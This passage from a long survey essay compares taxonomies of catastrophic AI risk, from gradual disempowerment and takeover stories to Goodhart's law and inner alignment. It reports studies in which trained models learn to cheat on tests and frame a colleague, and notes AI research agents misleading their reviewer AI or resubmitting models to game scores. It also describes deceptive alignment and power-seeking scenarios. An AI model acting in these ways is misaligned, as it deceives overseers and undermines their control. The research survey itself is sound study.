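| Another alignment failure story | Gradual | Many | A world that looks good to people and sensors |
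| Production web | Gradual | Many | Maximum production |
| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Gradual | Many | Unrelated goals that make influence useful |
| Soft takeoff, then decisive advantage | Gradual | One | Either kind of wrong goal |

They also list secondary variables, such as competitive pressure, how similar the AIs are and what makes the takeover irreversible.

The quality of a measure matters even if every measure is imperfect. AIs that pursue a good approximation of what people want may leave some people alone, because killing them would show up in the measurements. AIs that only maximize production have no such reason to spare anyone, and might use up the drinking water and oxygen. They would also become dangerous earlier, since they would not first have to learn how to keep people satisfied. One advantage of the worse measure is that it is likely to cause smaller accidents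 first, which would give people a warning.

If goals are divided into those people chose badly and those nobody chose, the three variables give eight combinations, and the seven scenarios cover all but one. None of them describes a sudden jump after which many AIs take over, each with a goal nobody chose, though nothing rules this out.

Clarke and Martin refer to a survey that asked leading researchers in AI safety and governance to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe. According to a comment under the post, the researchers gave an average probability of 16 per cent to the brain in a box, the baseline story that shaped most of the early schemes. They gave 18 per cent to Christiano's first failure, 16 per cent to his second, 26 per cent to war and misuse, and 25 per cent to everything else.

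### Decisive and accumulative risks

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes by how the damage spreads. In a decisive catastrophe, each gain in power helps a superintelligence make the next. In an accumulative one, problems from many ordinary AI systems make one another worse until society is so fragile that a single shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have ruined public debate, and people no longer trust their governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, a blackout that a society without this earlier damage might have survived. Financial markets crash, riots break out, and governments cannot cooperate because each has a crisis at home. Regional conflicts grow into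 larger wars.

One objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Economies and supply chains recovered from the pandemic, so it is a poor example of permanence.

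Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting problems. Kasirzadeh answers that this complexity is realistic and that regulators could watch for warning signs, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. The comparison is reasonable, but Kasirzadeh does not say how to set the thresholds for acting on those signs. Without thresholds, the theory can more easily explain a collapse afterwards than predict one.

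### Gradual disempowerment

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society breaks down without anyone handing power to an AI, and the AIs may break down too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different slow route, in which the economy and the state keep functioning but no longer serve people.

The argument starts with why these institutions serve people at all. Part of the reason is deliberate control, such as voting, strikes and boycotts. The rest is that institutions need people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because their work is useful to somebody. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy. A government that depends on taxes from workers also has a reason to keep them healthy, educated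 and reasonably content.

If AI does the work better and more cheaply, this second kind of influence disappears. Companies that insist on human decisions lose to competitors that let AI decide. Students have less reason to learn skills that AI will soon have, which makes switching to AI more attractive. A state funded by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens less. The AI companies can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws make them wealthier.

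This could happen even if no AI deceived anyone or sought power, and each did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making individual AIs obey their designers would not be enough to prevent it. Policy researchers call this kind of risk structural.

They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may be well off but have a shrinking say in what happens. Suppose human spending starts at 70 per cent of the economy and doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. People can buy twice as much as before, but their share has fallen to 1.4 per cent. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs. If AIs bidding for land and energy then tripled the price of necessities, people's doubled spending would buy a third less of them than at the start.

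Kulveit and colleagues count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe, even if people live comfortably. Barrett and Baum's model does not treat the loss of control as a catastrophe in itself, so it would exclude cases where people are disempowered but comfortable. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values.

### "Gradual" covers two different dangers

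*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both slow routes into one class, "gradual loss of control". It defines the class as Kasirzadeh does, with small disruptions that weaken society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But its example, in which AI replaces human workers until they cannot afford to live, needs no critical event. The paper also rates three of the class's six characteristics as "variable", including whether humans or AIs cause the harm.

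Keeping the two apart would be more helpful, because they need different remedies. Spare power stations and a better-informed public would make a society more likely to survive Kasirzadeh's blackout, but would do little for people whose labour nobody needs. Those people would need another source of income and political influence. A very stable society might even be worse for them, because its institutions could ignore them indefinitely.

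Gradual and sudden routes also overlap. Christiano's slow failure can end in a sudden one, and a soft takeoff can end with one AI defeating all the others. Sotala notes that an AI that gained power gradually could still go through an intelligence explosion later. A classification would describe such cases better if it recorded how quickly people hand over power and how quickly they lose the ability to take it back, instead of offering a choice between two classes.

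### Would people let it happen?

Kulveit and colleagues accept that new technology has usually made people better off and that workers have moved into new jobs, but they argue that earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. If AI can also make that decision, and do most other mental work, there may be no better job to move to. The argument depends on AI replacing nearly all human work, because people would keep some bargaining power if they remained essential to even a few important industries.

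It is harder to explain why people would not notice and stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual remedies weaken one another. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI would lobby the same state and influence what voters believe. Owning shares might not help either, since in Christiano's scenario advisers manipulate investors into thinking their money has had an effect.

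In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why people might be unable to change course later. Once they have delegated their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they have no other way to get it done, and the AIs are powerful enough to stop any attempt to replace them.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios leave out too much of how societies behave. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. In the same way, fear of AI could produce mass movements, bans or violent conflict long before AI could run an economy. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and expects countries to react differently, so some trends might stop or reverse.

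Jedlička also goes too far in claiming that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, considers only feedback that makes matters worse. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route allows for partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, boycotts and regulation. But in both accounts these counterforces always fail, and neither account shows that their failure is inevitable.

The outcome may depend on when people act. A strike becomes useless once AI can replace the workers the same day. If fear of AI leads people to organize early, as Jedlička expects, they will still have leverage. If they wait until their incomes fall, Kulveit and colleagues are probably right that they will have lost much of it. Early resistance could still end badly, because a country in violent conflict over AI might give more power to automated police and weapons.

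## Sorting by how training goes wrong

The routes to loss of control explain how an AI gains power, but not how it comes to have a goal that people would object to. Most of the early schemes assumed that programmers write the goal. Developers now mostly train AI instead, by choosing a way to score its behaviour and running an automatic process that adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the system until the scores are high. If the system has a goal, it is somewhere in those numbers, and nobody can simply look it up.

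Schemes for trained systems sort failures by what went wrong in training. The score used in training may have been a poor measure of what the developers wanted, or it may have been a good measure and the system still learned something else.

### Five kinds of accident

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents by where in the process the mistake happened. By "accident" they meant that designers had a task in mind and the system they built for it did something harmful that they had not expected. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices:

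| What went wrong | Problem | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | It covers a mess with something it can't see through |
| Checking the right objective often costs too much | Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every stray object, so it throws out someone's phone |
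| The system learns badly | Unsafe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The system learns badly | Distributional shift | It uses its office habits on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence because they thought extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. Researchers could test the paper's five problems on the systems of 2016, and could also see why the obvious remedies fail. If designers penalise a robot for any change to a room, it will try to stop people from changing anything. If they penalise it for having the power to cause damage, it might smash a vase so that it can't break it later.

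The five classes overlap. A robot that covers up a mess is hacking its reward, but it succeeds only because nobody checks under the cover, which is an oversight problem. "Distributional shift" also combines two failures that later researchers separated. A robot on the factory floor might be unable to do the work, or it might work skilfully towards the wrong goal.

### Four ways a measure can fail

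Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, commonly summarized as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four variants according to why the measure, or "proxy", stops tracking the goal.

The simplest kind is "regressional". *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players.

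Suppose an option's score on the proxy, *M*, equals its true value, *G*, plus an independent error. If *G* and the error both follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances *s*² and *t*², the average true value of the options that score *m* is:

E(*G* | *M* = *m*) = *m* × *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²)

When the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so an option that scores 4 is worth 2 on average, and the rest of the score is luck. Choosing the highest-scoring option still makes sense, because an option that scores 8 is worth 4 on average, but anyone who expects it to be worth 8 will be disappointed on average.

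The result is worse if errors are usually small but occasionally enormous. Suppose true values range from −5 to 5, and one option in 1,000 has an error of 100 while the others have none. An option that scores 100 is then worth 0, which is less than an option that scores 4 and has no error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if large errors are common enough compared with large true values, the top options tend to have lower true value the higher they score, so a more powerful optimizer does more harm past that point.

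The other three variants involve more than noise:

- In the extremal variant, selection leads to conditions in which the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may predict storm damage well until the wind exceeds what the gauge can measure.
- In the causal variant, someone changes the proxy without changing the goal, like a teacher who raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything.
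- In the adversarial variant, somebody with different aims exploits the proxy. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

These variants matter for modern AI because developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train another model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how a reward model might learn that long answers are good, because informative answers tend to be long. The model trained on its scores would then write longer answers that were no better. The paper left out the adversarial variant because the models of the time were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately.

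Manheim and Garrabrant's division is useful because the variants have different remedies. Someone who knows the size of the errors can discount a high score, but discounting won't stop people from gaming the measure. All four variants concern the measure, so they do not cover a system that receives the right score throughout training and still learns a different goal.

### Outer and inner alignment

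Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave that second problem its own class. They considered what would happen if training produced a system that itself searched through possible plans for the one that best met some objective. They called such a system a "mesa-optimizer". Its objective might differ from the one its developers used to train it, which leaves two gaps to close:

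- Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers want and what training rewards.
- Inner alignment means closing the gap between what training rewards and what the system pursues.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" draws an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with goals of their own, and some decide not to have children. In a more technical example, programmers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. The agent could learn to look for doors or for red things, and would earn the same reward either way. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would go to those objects instead of the door.

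The worst case is "deceptive alignment", in which the system works out what training rewards and does it only to further its own objective. Ordinary training could therefore lead to a treacherous turn without anyone programming a bad goal.

The two gaps can also cancel out. Suppose the programmers want the agent to find doors but mistakenly reward it for reaching anything red, and the only red things in training are doors. If the agent learns to find doors, it has failed both outer and inner alignment, yet it does what they wanted. Counting gaps therefore doesn't show whether a system is safe.

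Inner alignment is also hard to check because its definition depends on what happens inside the system. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. A neural network might likewise behave as if it had an objective when it has only learned a large collection of habits.

### Goal misgeneralisation

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced this internal test with a behavioural one. Under its definition, a system misgeneralises its goal if, in a new situation, it can still do what its designers wanted but behaves consistently with some other goal. The paper distinguishes this from specification gaming, in which the designers' specification is flawed, because here the system received correct feedback throughout training.

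In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated 3D world earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always used a wrong order. The agent skilfully avoided obstacles but kept following the new bot, even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting.

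When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they call a capability failure. This was less harmful than following the wrong bot, because the stuck agent lost nothing, while the agent that followed the wrong bot ended with a score well below zero.

The same thing can happen without rewards. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two letters before doing a sum. When asked for 6 + 2, it first replied "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to always ask at least one question, a rule that fitted every example it had seen.

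More varied training can help. In a simple game, an agent trained on rounds of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, learned to collect shields. In rounds of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer of the apples that earned points. An agent trained on rounds of 100 steps had seen the game without monsters and did not make this mistake. But to use this remedy, designers must guess which new situations will matter, which is much harder outside a game.

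### The DeepMind review

In 2022, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind used specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation to sort other people's accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Their companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, summarises ten of these "threat models". The review sorts each one by its technical cause and by the path from that cause to catastrophe:

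| Technical cause | Path | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | An AI seeks power | 5 | An AI learns to satisfy its evaluators, then takes over when they lose control of it |
| Goal misgeneralisation | An AI seeks power | 2 | An AI's abilities extend to new fields but its good behaviour does not |
| Specification gaming | An AI seeks power | 1 | An AI tampers with the sensor that reports its reward |
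| Specification gaming | Many systems interact | 2 | Automated companies maximize production until people run out of water and air |

The review classifies Christiano's two failures differently. It puts the slow one, in which AIs pursue what people can measure, under specification gaming and interacting systems. The one with influence-seeking AIs results from both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, and leads to power-seeking. None of the ten threat models combines goal misgeneralisation alone with interacting systems. Kenton and colleagues treated this as a gap in the literature that someone might fill, and gave no argument that the combination was impossible.

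The team also agreed on which threat model would be the most likely explanation if misaligned AI caused an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, which belongs to the largest group, an AI acquires an unintended goal through a mixture of both causes, seeks power as a means to that goal, and deceives people so that they won't stop it. The closest existing account was Ajeya Cotra's, in which a company trains a single model on human feedback across many tasks and takes only basic precautions. The model comes to understand that it is in training, so it behaves well while people are in control.

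One reader objected that this story has more steps than it needs. Training on human approval already rewards answers that fool people, so AIs could mislead everyone without any plan to seize power, and society could still lose control. A member of the team replied that extra detail is worth having if the more detailed story still covers most of the probability and suggests a remedy. They guessed, speaking only for themselves, that the odds were about 20 to 1 that a catastrophe from misalignment would involve explicit deception. The point about remedies is a good one, because if an AI knows it is deceiving people, researchers can try to extract that knowledge from it.

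The review classifies a failure as specification gaming if any of the feedback the AI received in training was bad. Good feedback rewards exactly what a competent, well-motivated AI would have done. By this test, the agent rewarded for reaching red things was not gaming its specification, since every red thing it met in training was a door. But Kenton and colleagues admit that one bad score among a billion good ones is enough to put a failure in this class, even if that score made no difference.

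The sensor example shows how hard it is to separate specification gaming from goal misgeneralisation. An AI is rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature, as measured by a thermometer. It could learn to care about the room's temperature or about the thermometer's reading. If the thermometer was accurate throughout training, all the feedback was good, so by the review's own test an AI that later tampers with the thermometer has misgeneralised. But the review lists the case under specification gaming. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that such tampering can count as goal misgeneralisation, and that both causes can occur together.

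Despite this, the pair is still used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains how misalignment arises using the same two categories, which it calls goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. For the first, it cites an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. For the second, it describes an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the usual spot. Policy schemes treat misalignment as a single class among several, as Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2025) do at Google DeepMind.

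### Old classes and new

The older classes correspond only roughly to the newer ones:

| Older class | Nearest newer class | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Perverse instantiation | Specification gaming | The older class concerns a goal that programmers state, the newer one the feedback they give |
| Infrastructure profusion | Power-seeking | This is a path to catastrophe, and either cause can lead to it |
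| Mind crime | Negative side effects | The harm is inside the AI's computation, where a robot's designers would not look |
| Technical failure | Goal misgeneralisation | The older class also includes systems that simply break |
| Philosophical failure | Specification gaming | An AI that faithfully imposes a bad political system isn't gaming anything |
| Treacherous turn | Deceptive alignment | The older term names the moment of betrayal, the newer one the condition that leads to it |

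Bostrom's three malignant failure modes leave out goal misgeneralisation because he assumes that the AI has the goal its programmers gave it. The AI that paralyses people's faces is pursuing the goal it was given, which is to make them smile. The coin-collecting agent does not achieve its intended goal even in a perverse way, because it leaves the coin where it is. Rewording its instructions would not have helped, since the reward was already correct. A superintelligence with a misgeneralised goal might still go on to infrastructure profusion, but Bostrom's classes would describe only what it did next, not how it came to have the wrong goal.

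Yudkowsky's smile recogniser comes closer to goal misgeneralisation, because it classified every training picture correctly and still learned the wrong rule. His category of technical failure could include goal misgeneralisation well before the term existed, but it mixed such cases with capability failures. The two need different tests, because an engineer can detect a capability failure when the system stops working, while a system with the wrong goal keeps working well.

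### What models learn from reward hacking

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation are easy to separate in a maze with red doors. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether the two remain separate when a language model learns to cheat. They trained models to write programs and rewarded them when the programs passed automatic tests, but left loopholes that let the models pass without solving the problem. They then checked whether the models misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming. Researchers call broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training "emergent misalignment".

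In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom, working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce a 2025 result from Anthropic. They used four openly available models with between 7 billion and 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In one version, they described the loopholes and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most of the settings tried.

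The wider misbehaviour varied. In the four worst runs of this version, the models gave misaligned answers to general questions 1 to 2 per cent of the time. But in a test where a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking the law, the rate was 4 to 27 per cent. In another version, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 invented documents before training, and one run reached 65 per cent. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the two versions, the largest model became slightly better behaved.

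Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found even less wider misbehaviour. They trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a more varied set of programming tasks without telling them that loopholes existed. Both models learned to cheat and did so more often on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game. Yet they scored close to zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour, apart from one that Kimi had sometimes failed before training. Yudelson and Ivanov also told a model during training that cheating was evil, hoping that cheating anyway would make it misbehave more broadly, but this made almost no difference.

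Both models still became broadly misaligned when researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general disposition, but admit their training may have been too short or too limited to produce one.

The most informative experiment for classification, reported by Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs*, changed what cheating meant to the model but left the loopholes in place. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. They ran the training four or five times for each condition and combined ten measures of misbehaviour into one score. Misbehaviour rose as the model began to cheat, and by the end of training the model cheated almost every time.

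In another condition, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. It still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour score stayed close to that of models that had never learned to cheat. The faulty tests were the same in both conditions, so the flaw in the specification alone cannot explain the wider misbehaviour. How the model interpreted its own cheating also mattered. But the result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from the same method.

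They then tried to give the model this idea in advance, using about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of cheating, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. Asking a model about its attitudes would therefore have poorly predicted how it would generalise.

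These studies support treating the two causes as separate but able to occur together. A model that cheats on its tests is engaging in specification gaming. If it then frames a colleague, it has also applied the wrong lesson in a new situation, but the first failure does not always lead to the second. Shah and colleagues' definition fits these cases poorly because it requires correct feedback in training, and these models received bad feedback. The DeepMind review allows both causes in the same case, which fits the evidence better. It would be better still to record a separate answer for each cause instead of choosing one class.

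Goal misgeneralisation and faulty specification are also hard to separate when one model is used to train another. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that reward models, too, can become broadly misaligned after narrow harmful training, with little loss of general ability. Developers often download ready-made reward models and use them to train other systems. If a reward model has generalised badly, it gives bad feedback to the next model, so goal misgeneralisation in the first becomes a faulty specification for the second.

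### Ten failures to measure

Another way to classify failures in trained models is by behaviour, without asking about the cause. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten that public tests can measure:

- Four concern honesty and accuracy: deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, and sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.
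- Two involve hostile input. In a jailbreak, someone disguises a harmful request. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model is processing.
- The other four are power-seeking, reward hacking, social bias and violations of privacy.

Teams of AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce each of the ten failures in a small model. They worked for up to 48 hours and could see their scores on several tests, but not on one that Chen and colleagues kept hidden. For every failure, the model trained with the top-scoring method did better than the original model on the hidden test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimized for only one test, the results did not generalize, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

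Twenty-eight experienced researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones, so part of it is probably luck, as in the regressional variant.

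These results do not show how much the ten classes overlap, because Chen and colleagues used different small models for different failures. A method that reduced deception in one model might also have reduced reward hacking, but nobody measured that. A remedy for one failure can make another worse, which is some evidence for keeping the classes separate. For example, training a model to give consistent answers can reduce sycophancy but also strengthen bad tendencies it already has.

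For this reason, Chen and colleagues handled all ten failures together when they moved to a more powerful system. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and rejected any method that made one of the ten failures significantly worse. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples and reached a safety score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released.

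The agents doing the research sometimes cheated too. Chen and colleagues found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping a noisy test would give it a higher score. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the AI that reviewed its plans, which is the adversarial behaviour that had seemed beyond the models of 2022. Those eight cases count as reward hacking if classified by the agent's goal, and as deception if classified by how it pursued that goal.

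## Sorting by human responsibility

Another group of classifications sorts failures by the people and institutions that let the harm happen. A fault in training can explain why an AI cheats on its tests, but not why its developers left loopholes in the tests or released the model anyway. They may not have known about the cheating, or they may have known and feared falling behind a competitor.

### Misuse, accident and structure

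By 2019, people working on AI policy usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for example to make a fake video of a politician. In an accident, the system does something nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both classes concern only the last step before the harm and so leave out harms that nobody caused alone.

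Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The timetables interlocked so closely that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. According to one prominent account, which historians still debate, this helped cause and widen the war, although the trains worked properly and nobody misused them. AI could similarly undermine nuclear deterrence. If it became good enough at tracking submarines and missiles, a country might fear losing its weapons to a surprise attack and strike first in a crisis, starting a war that need not involve any AI.

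Competition can also affect how people build AI. Turchin and Denkenberger blame the 2018 Uber crash on the safety driver in one place and on the software in another. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give a third explanation. The car detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off its emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

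Zwetsloot and Dafoe treat a cause as structural if the risk would stay much the same had one person or organisation behaved differently. Suppose, with made-up figures, that ten companies are in a race and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does is 97 per cent. If one company drops out, it is still 96 per cent. But if a new law cuts each of the ten companies' chances to 3 per cent, it falls to 26 per cent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

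Whether a failure counts as structural can depend on how broadly someone describes it. By this test, the Uber crash itself was not structural, because one engineer might have prevented it by leaving the car's emergency braking on. The pressure to cut corners on safety was structural, because it would have remained whatever that engineer did.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure, alongside misuse and accidents, as a way of looking at any risk, not as a third class of risks. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a class of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries and can overlap with misuse and accidents.

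Negligence is also hard to place. In the comments under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a reader took the post to mean that much, perhaps most, of the existential risk comes from events that nobody intends but somebody negligently allows. Such events would fall between accident and misuse. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that "accident" can still imply blame, since people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. To Shah, "structural" suggests much more strongly that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company describing its own failure would therefore have a reason to prefer "structural" to "accident".

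### The TASRA tree

Critch and Russell base their whole scheme on accountability. They put up to five yes-or-no questions about the people who created the technology, and the first "no" determines the type:

| Question about the creators | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group, such as a company, primarily accountable for the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Do they expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
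| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Do they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Are they acting mainly for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

Five answers of "yes" give the sixth type, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell illustrate the first four types with short stories:

- **Type 1:** Employers use a free program to predict which applicants will be arrested. People with poor scores cannot find work, and some of them steal. The police use the same program to choose whom to investigate, and the arrests make the next predictions worse.
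- **Type 2:** A chatbot advises people to get some distance from whatever is causing them stress. This works well in trials on individuals. Then more than half of people in their twenties start using it, and whole groups of friends leave their jobs or colleges together.
- **Type 3:** An email assistant learns that people accept its suggestions more often when it makes them nervous about offending someone. After some years, a large part of the population has become distrustful.
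- **Type 4:** A company's automated testing finds that it can gain users by making them cause problems for one another that only its products can solve. Some employees complain, but it never seems a convenient time to change a profitable strategy.

The types help suggest remedies. For type 2, an AI could take into account how many copies of it are running. If it persuades one person to have lunch in Central Park, that person gets a relaxing walk, but if a million copies give the same advice, the park becomes unbearably crowded. Accounting for copies would not help with type 4, where the company already knows about the harm. For that type, Critch and Russell suggest industry standards, outside audits, and AI systems that auditors can understand.

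The yes-or-no questions make the tree exhaustive, but it can be hard to decide which people they refer to. The examples of type 5 include a delivery drone that someone adapts to carry explosives. The company that built the drone did not intend any harm, so if the company is the "creator", the case belongs in an earlier type. Type 2, for example, includes the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. The case belongs in type 5 only if the "creator" is the criminal who adapted the drone. Separate questions about the people who built, modified and used a system would remove this ambiguity but produce many more classes.

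Type 4, "wilful indifference", also covers people who are not indifferent. A company might think its superintelligence could kill everyone, but build it because it expects a rival to be less careful, then spend heavily on safety and fail anyway. Because this company is accountable and expects a substantial risk but does not intend harm, it falls into the same type as the company that ignored its employees' complaints. The five questions do not cover what the creators did to prevent the harm. This omission is serious for superintelligence, since leading AI executives had signed a statement about the risk of extinction only weeks before Critch and Russell published their scheme.

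The tree does not cover the AI's own intentions either. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) instead starts from whether anyone intended to kill. It considers only "omnicide", the killing of all or almost all humans, and divides it into five classes. In one, nobody intended to kill. In the other four, a state, an institution, an individual or small group, or the AI itself did.

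In the unintentional case, robots gain legal rights and come to do most of the world's work. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming it, and most people starve. In the case of intentional killing by an AI, two AIs take over and keep the surviving humans entertained until the economy no longer needs them, then use them as building material and fuel. The second story resembles infrastructure profusion, and calling it intentional is reasonable because the AIs know what will happen to the people. But the robots that cover the last farms with solar panels might also know that people will starve, so the distinction between the two classes depends on whether foreseeing deaths counts as intending them.

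Critch and Tsimerman assign each case to the first class that fits, so the classes do not overlap. If a state and a company both set out to kill, the case goes under "states", even if the company did most of the killing. This rule makes cases easy to count, but it is a poor way to assign blame. The scheme also leaves out extinction through falling birth rates and any takeover that leaves most people alive.

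### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, use four classes, each with its own kind of cause:

| Class | Kind of cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional | Terrorists use AI to design a disease |
| AI race | Environmental or structural | Armies hand decisions to automated weapons to keep up with rivals |
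| Organisational risks | Accidental | A laboratory with a poor safety culture leaks a dangerous model |
| Rogue AIs | Internal | An AI more intelligent than people deceives them and seeks power |

For malicious use, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which hoped to bring about the end of the world and killed 13 people in a 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway. It also describes a 2022 experiment that closely resembles Yampolskiy's case of the hacked medical AI. Researchers changed a drug-design AI to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons. For organisational risks, the paper cites disasters in which nobody wanted to hurt anyone, such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

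The four classes overlap mainly because a race can cause events that belong to the other three. A company hurrying to beat its rivals may cut its safety testing and have an accident. It may also release a model before adding safeguards against terrorists, or give an AI more control than anyone can safely take back.

Adding up the risks from all four classes can count the effect of an AI race twice. Suppose that without a race, malicious use, an organisational accident and a rogue AI each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the chance of at least one is about 6 per cent. If a race raises each chance to 5 per cent, the total rises to about 14 per cent. The race causes the extra 8 percentage points, but they are already included in the risk from the other three classes, so an analyst who listed them again under "AI race" would count them twice.

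The categories also overlap in other places. Hendrycks and colleagues put the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, although the result is a rogue AI. They put the theft of a model under organisational risks, although the thief may want it for malicious use. They also put recklessness under malicious use, with the example of a research team that publishes a biological AI to save lives, which somebody else then uses to make a weapon. The team was not malicious, and a better-run organisation might have stopped the publication.

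Listing the AI race separately is still useful because international agreements and safety regulations could reduce all three of the other risks at once. Someone who looked only at the final event might recommend better security after a theft and better testing after an accident, without asking why so many companies were neglecting both.

### What institutions adopted

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's version, which has four "risk areas":

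- In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
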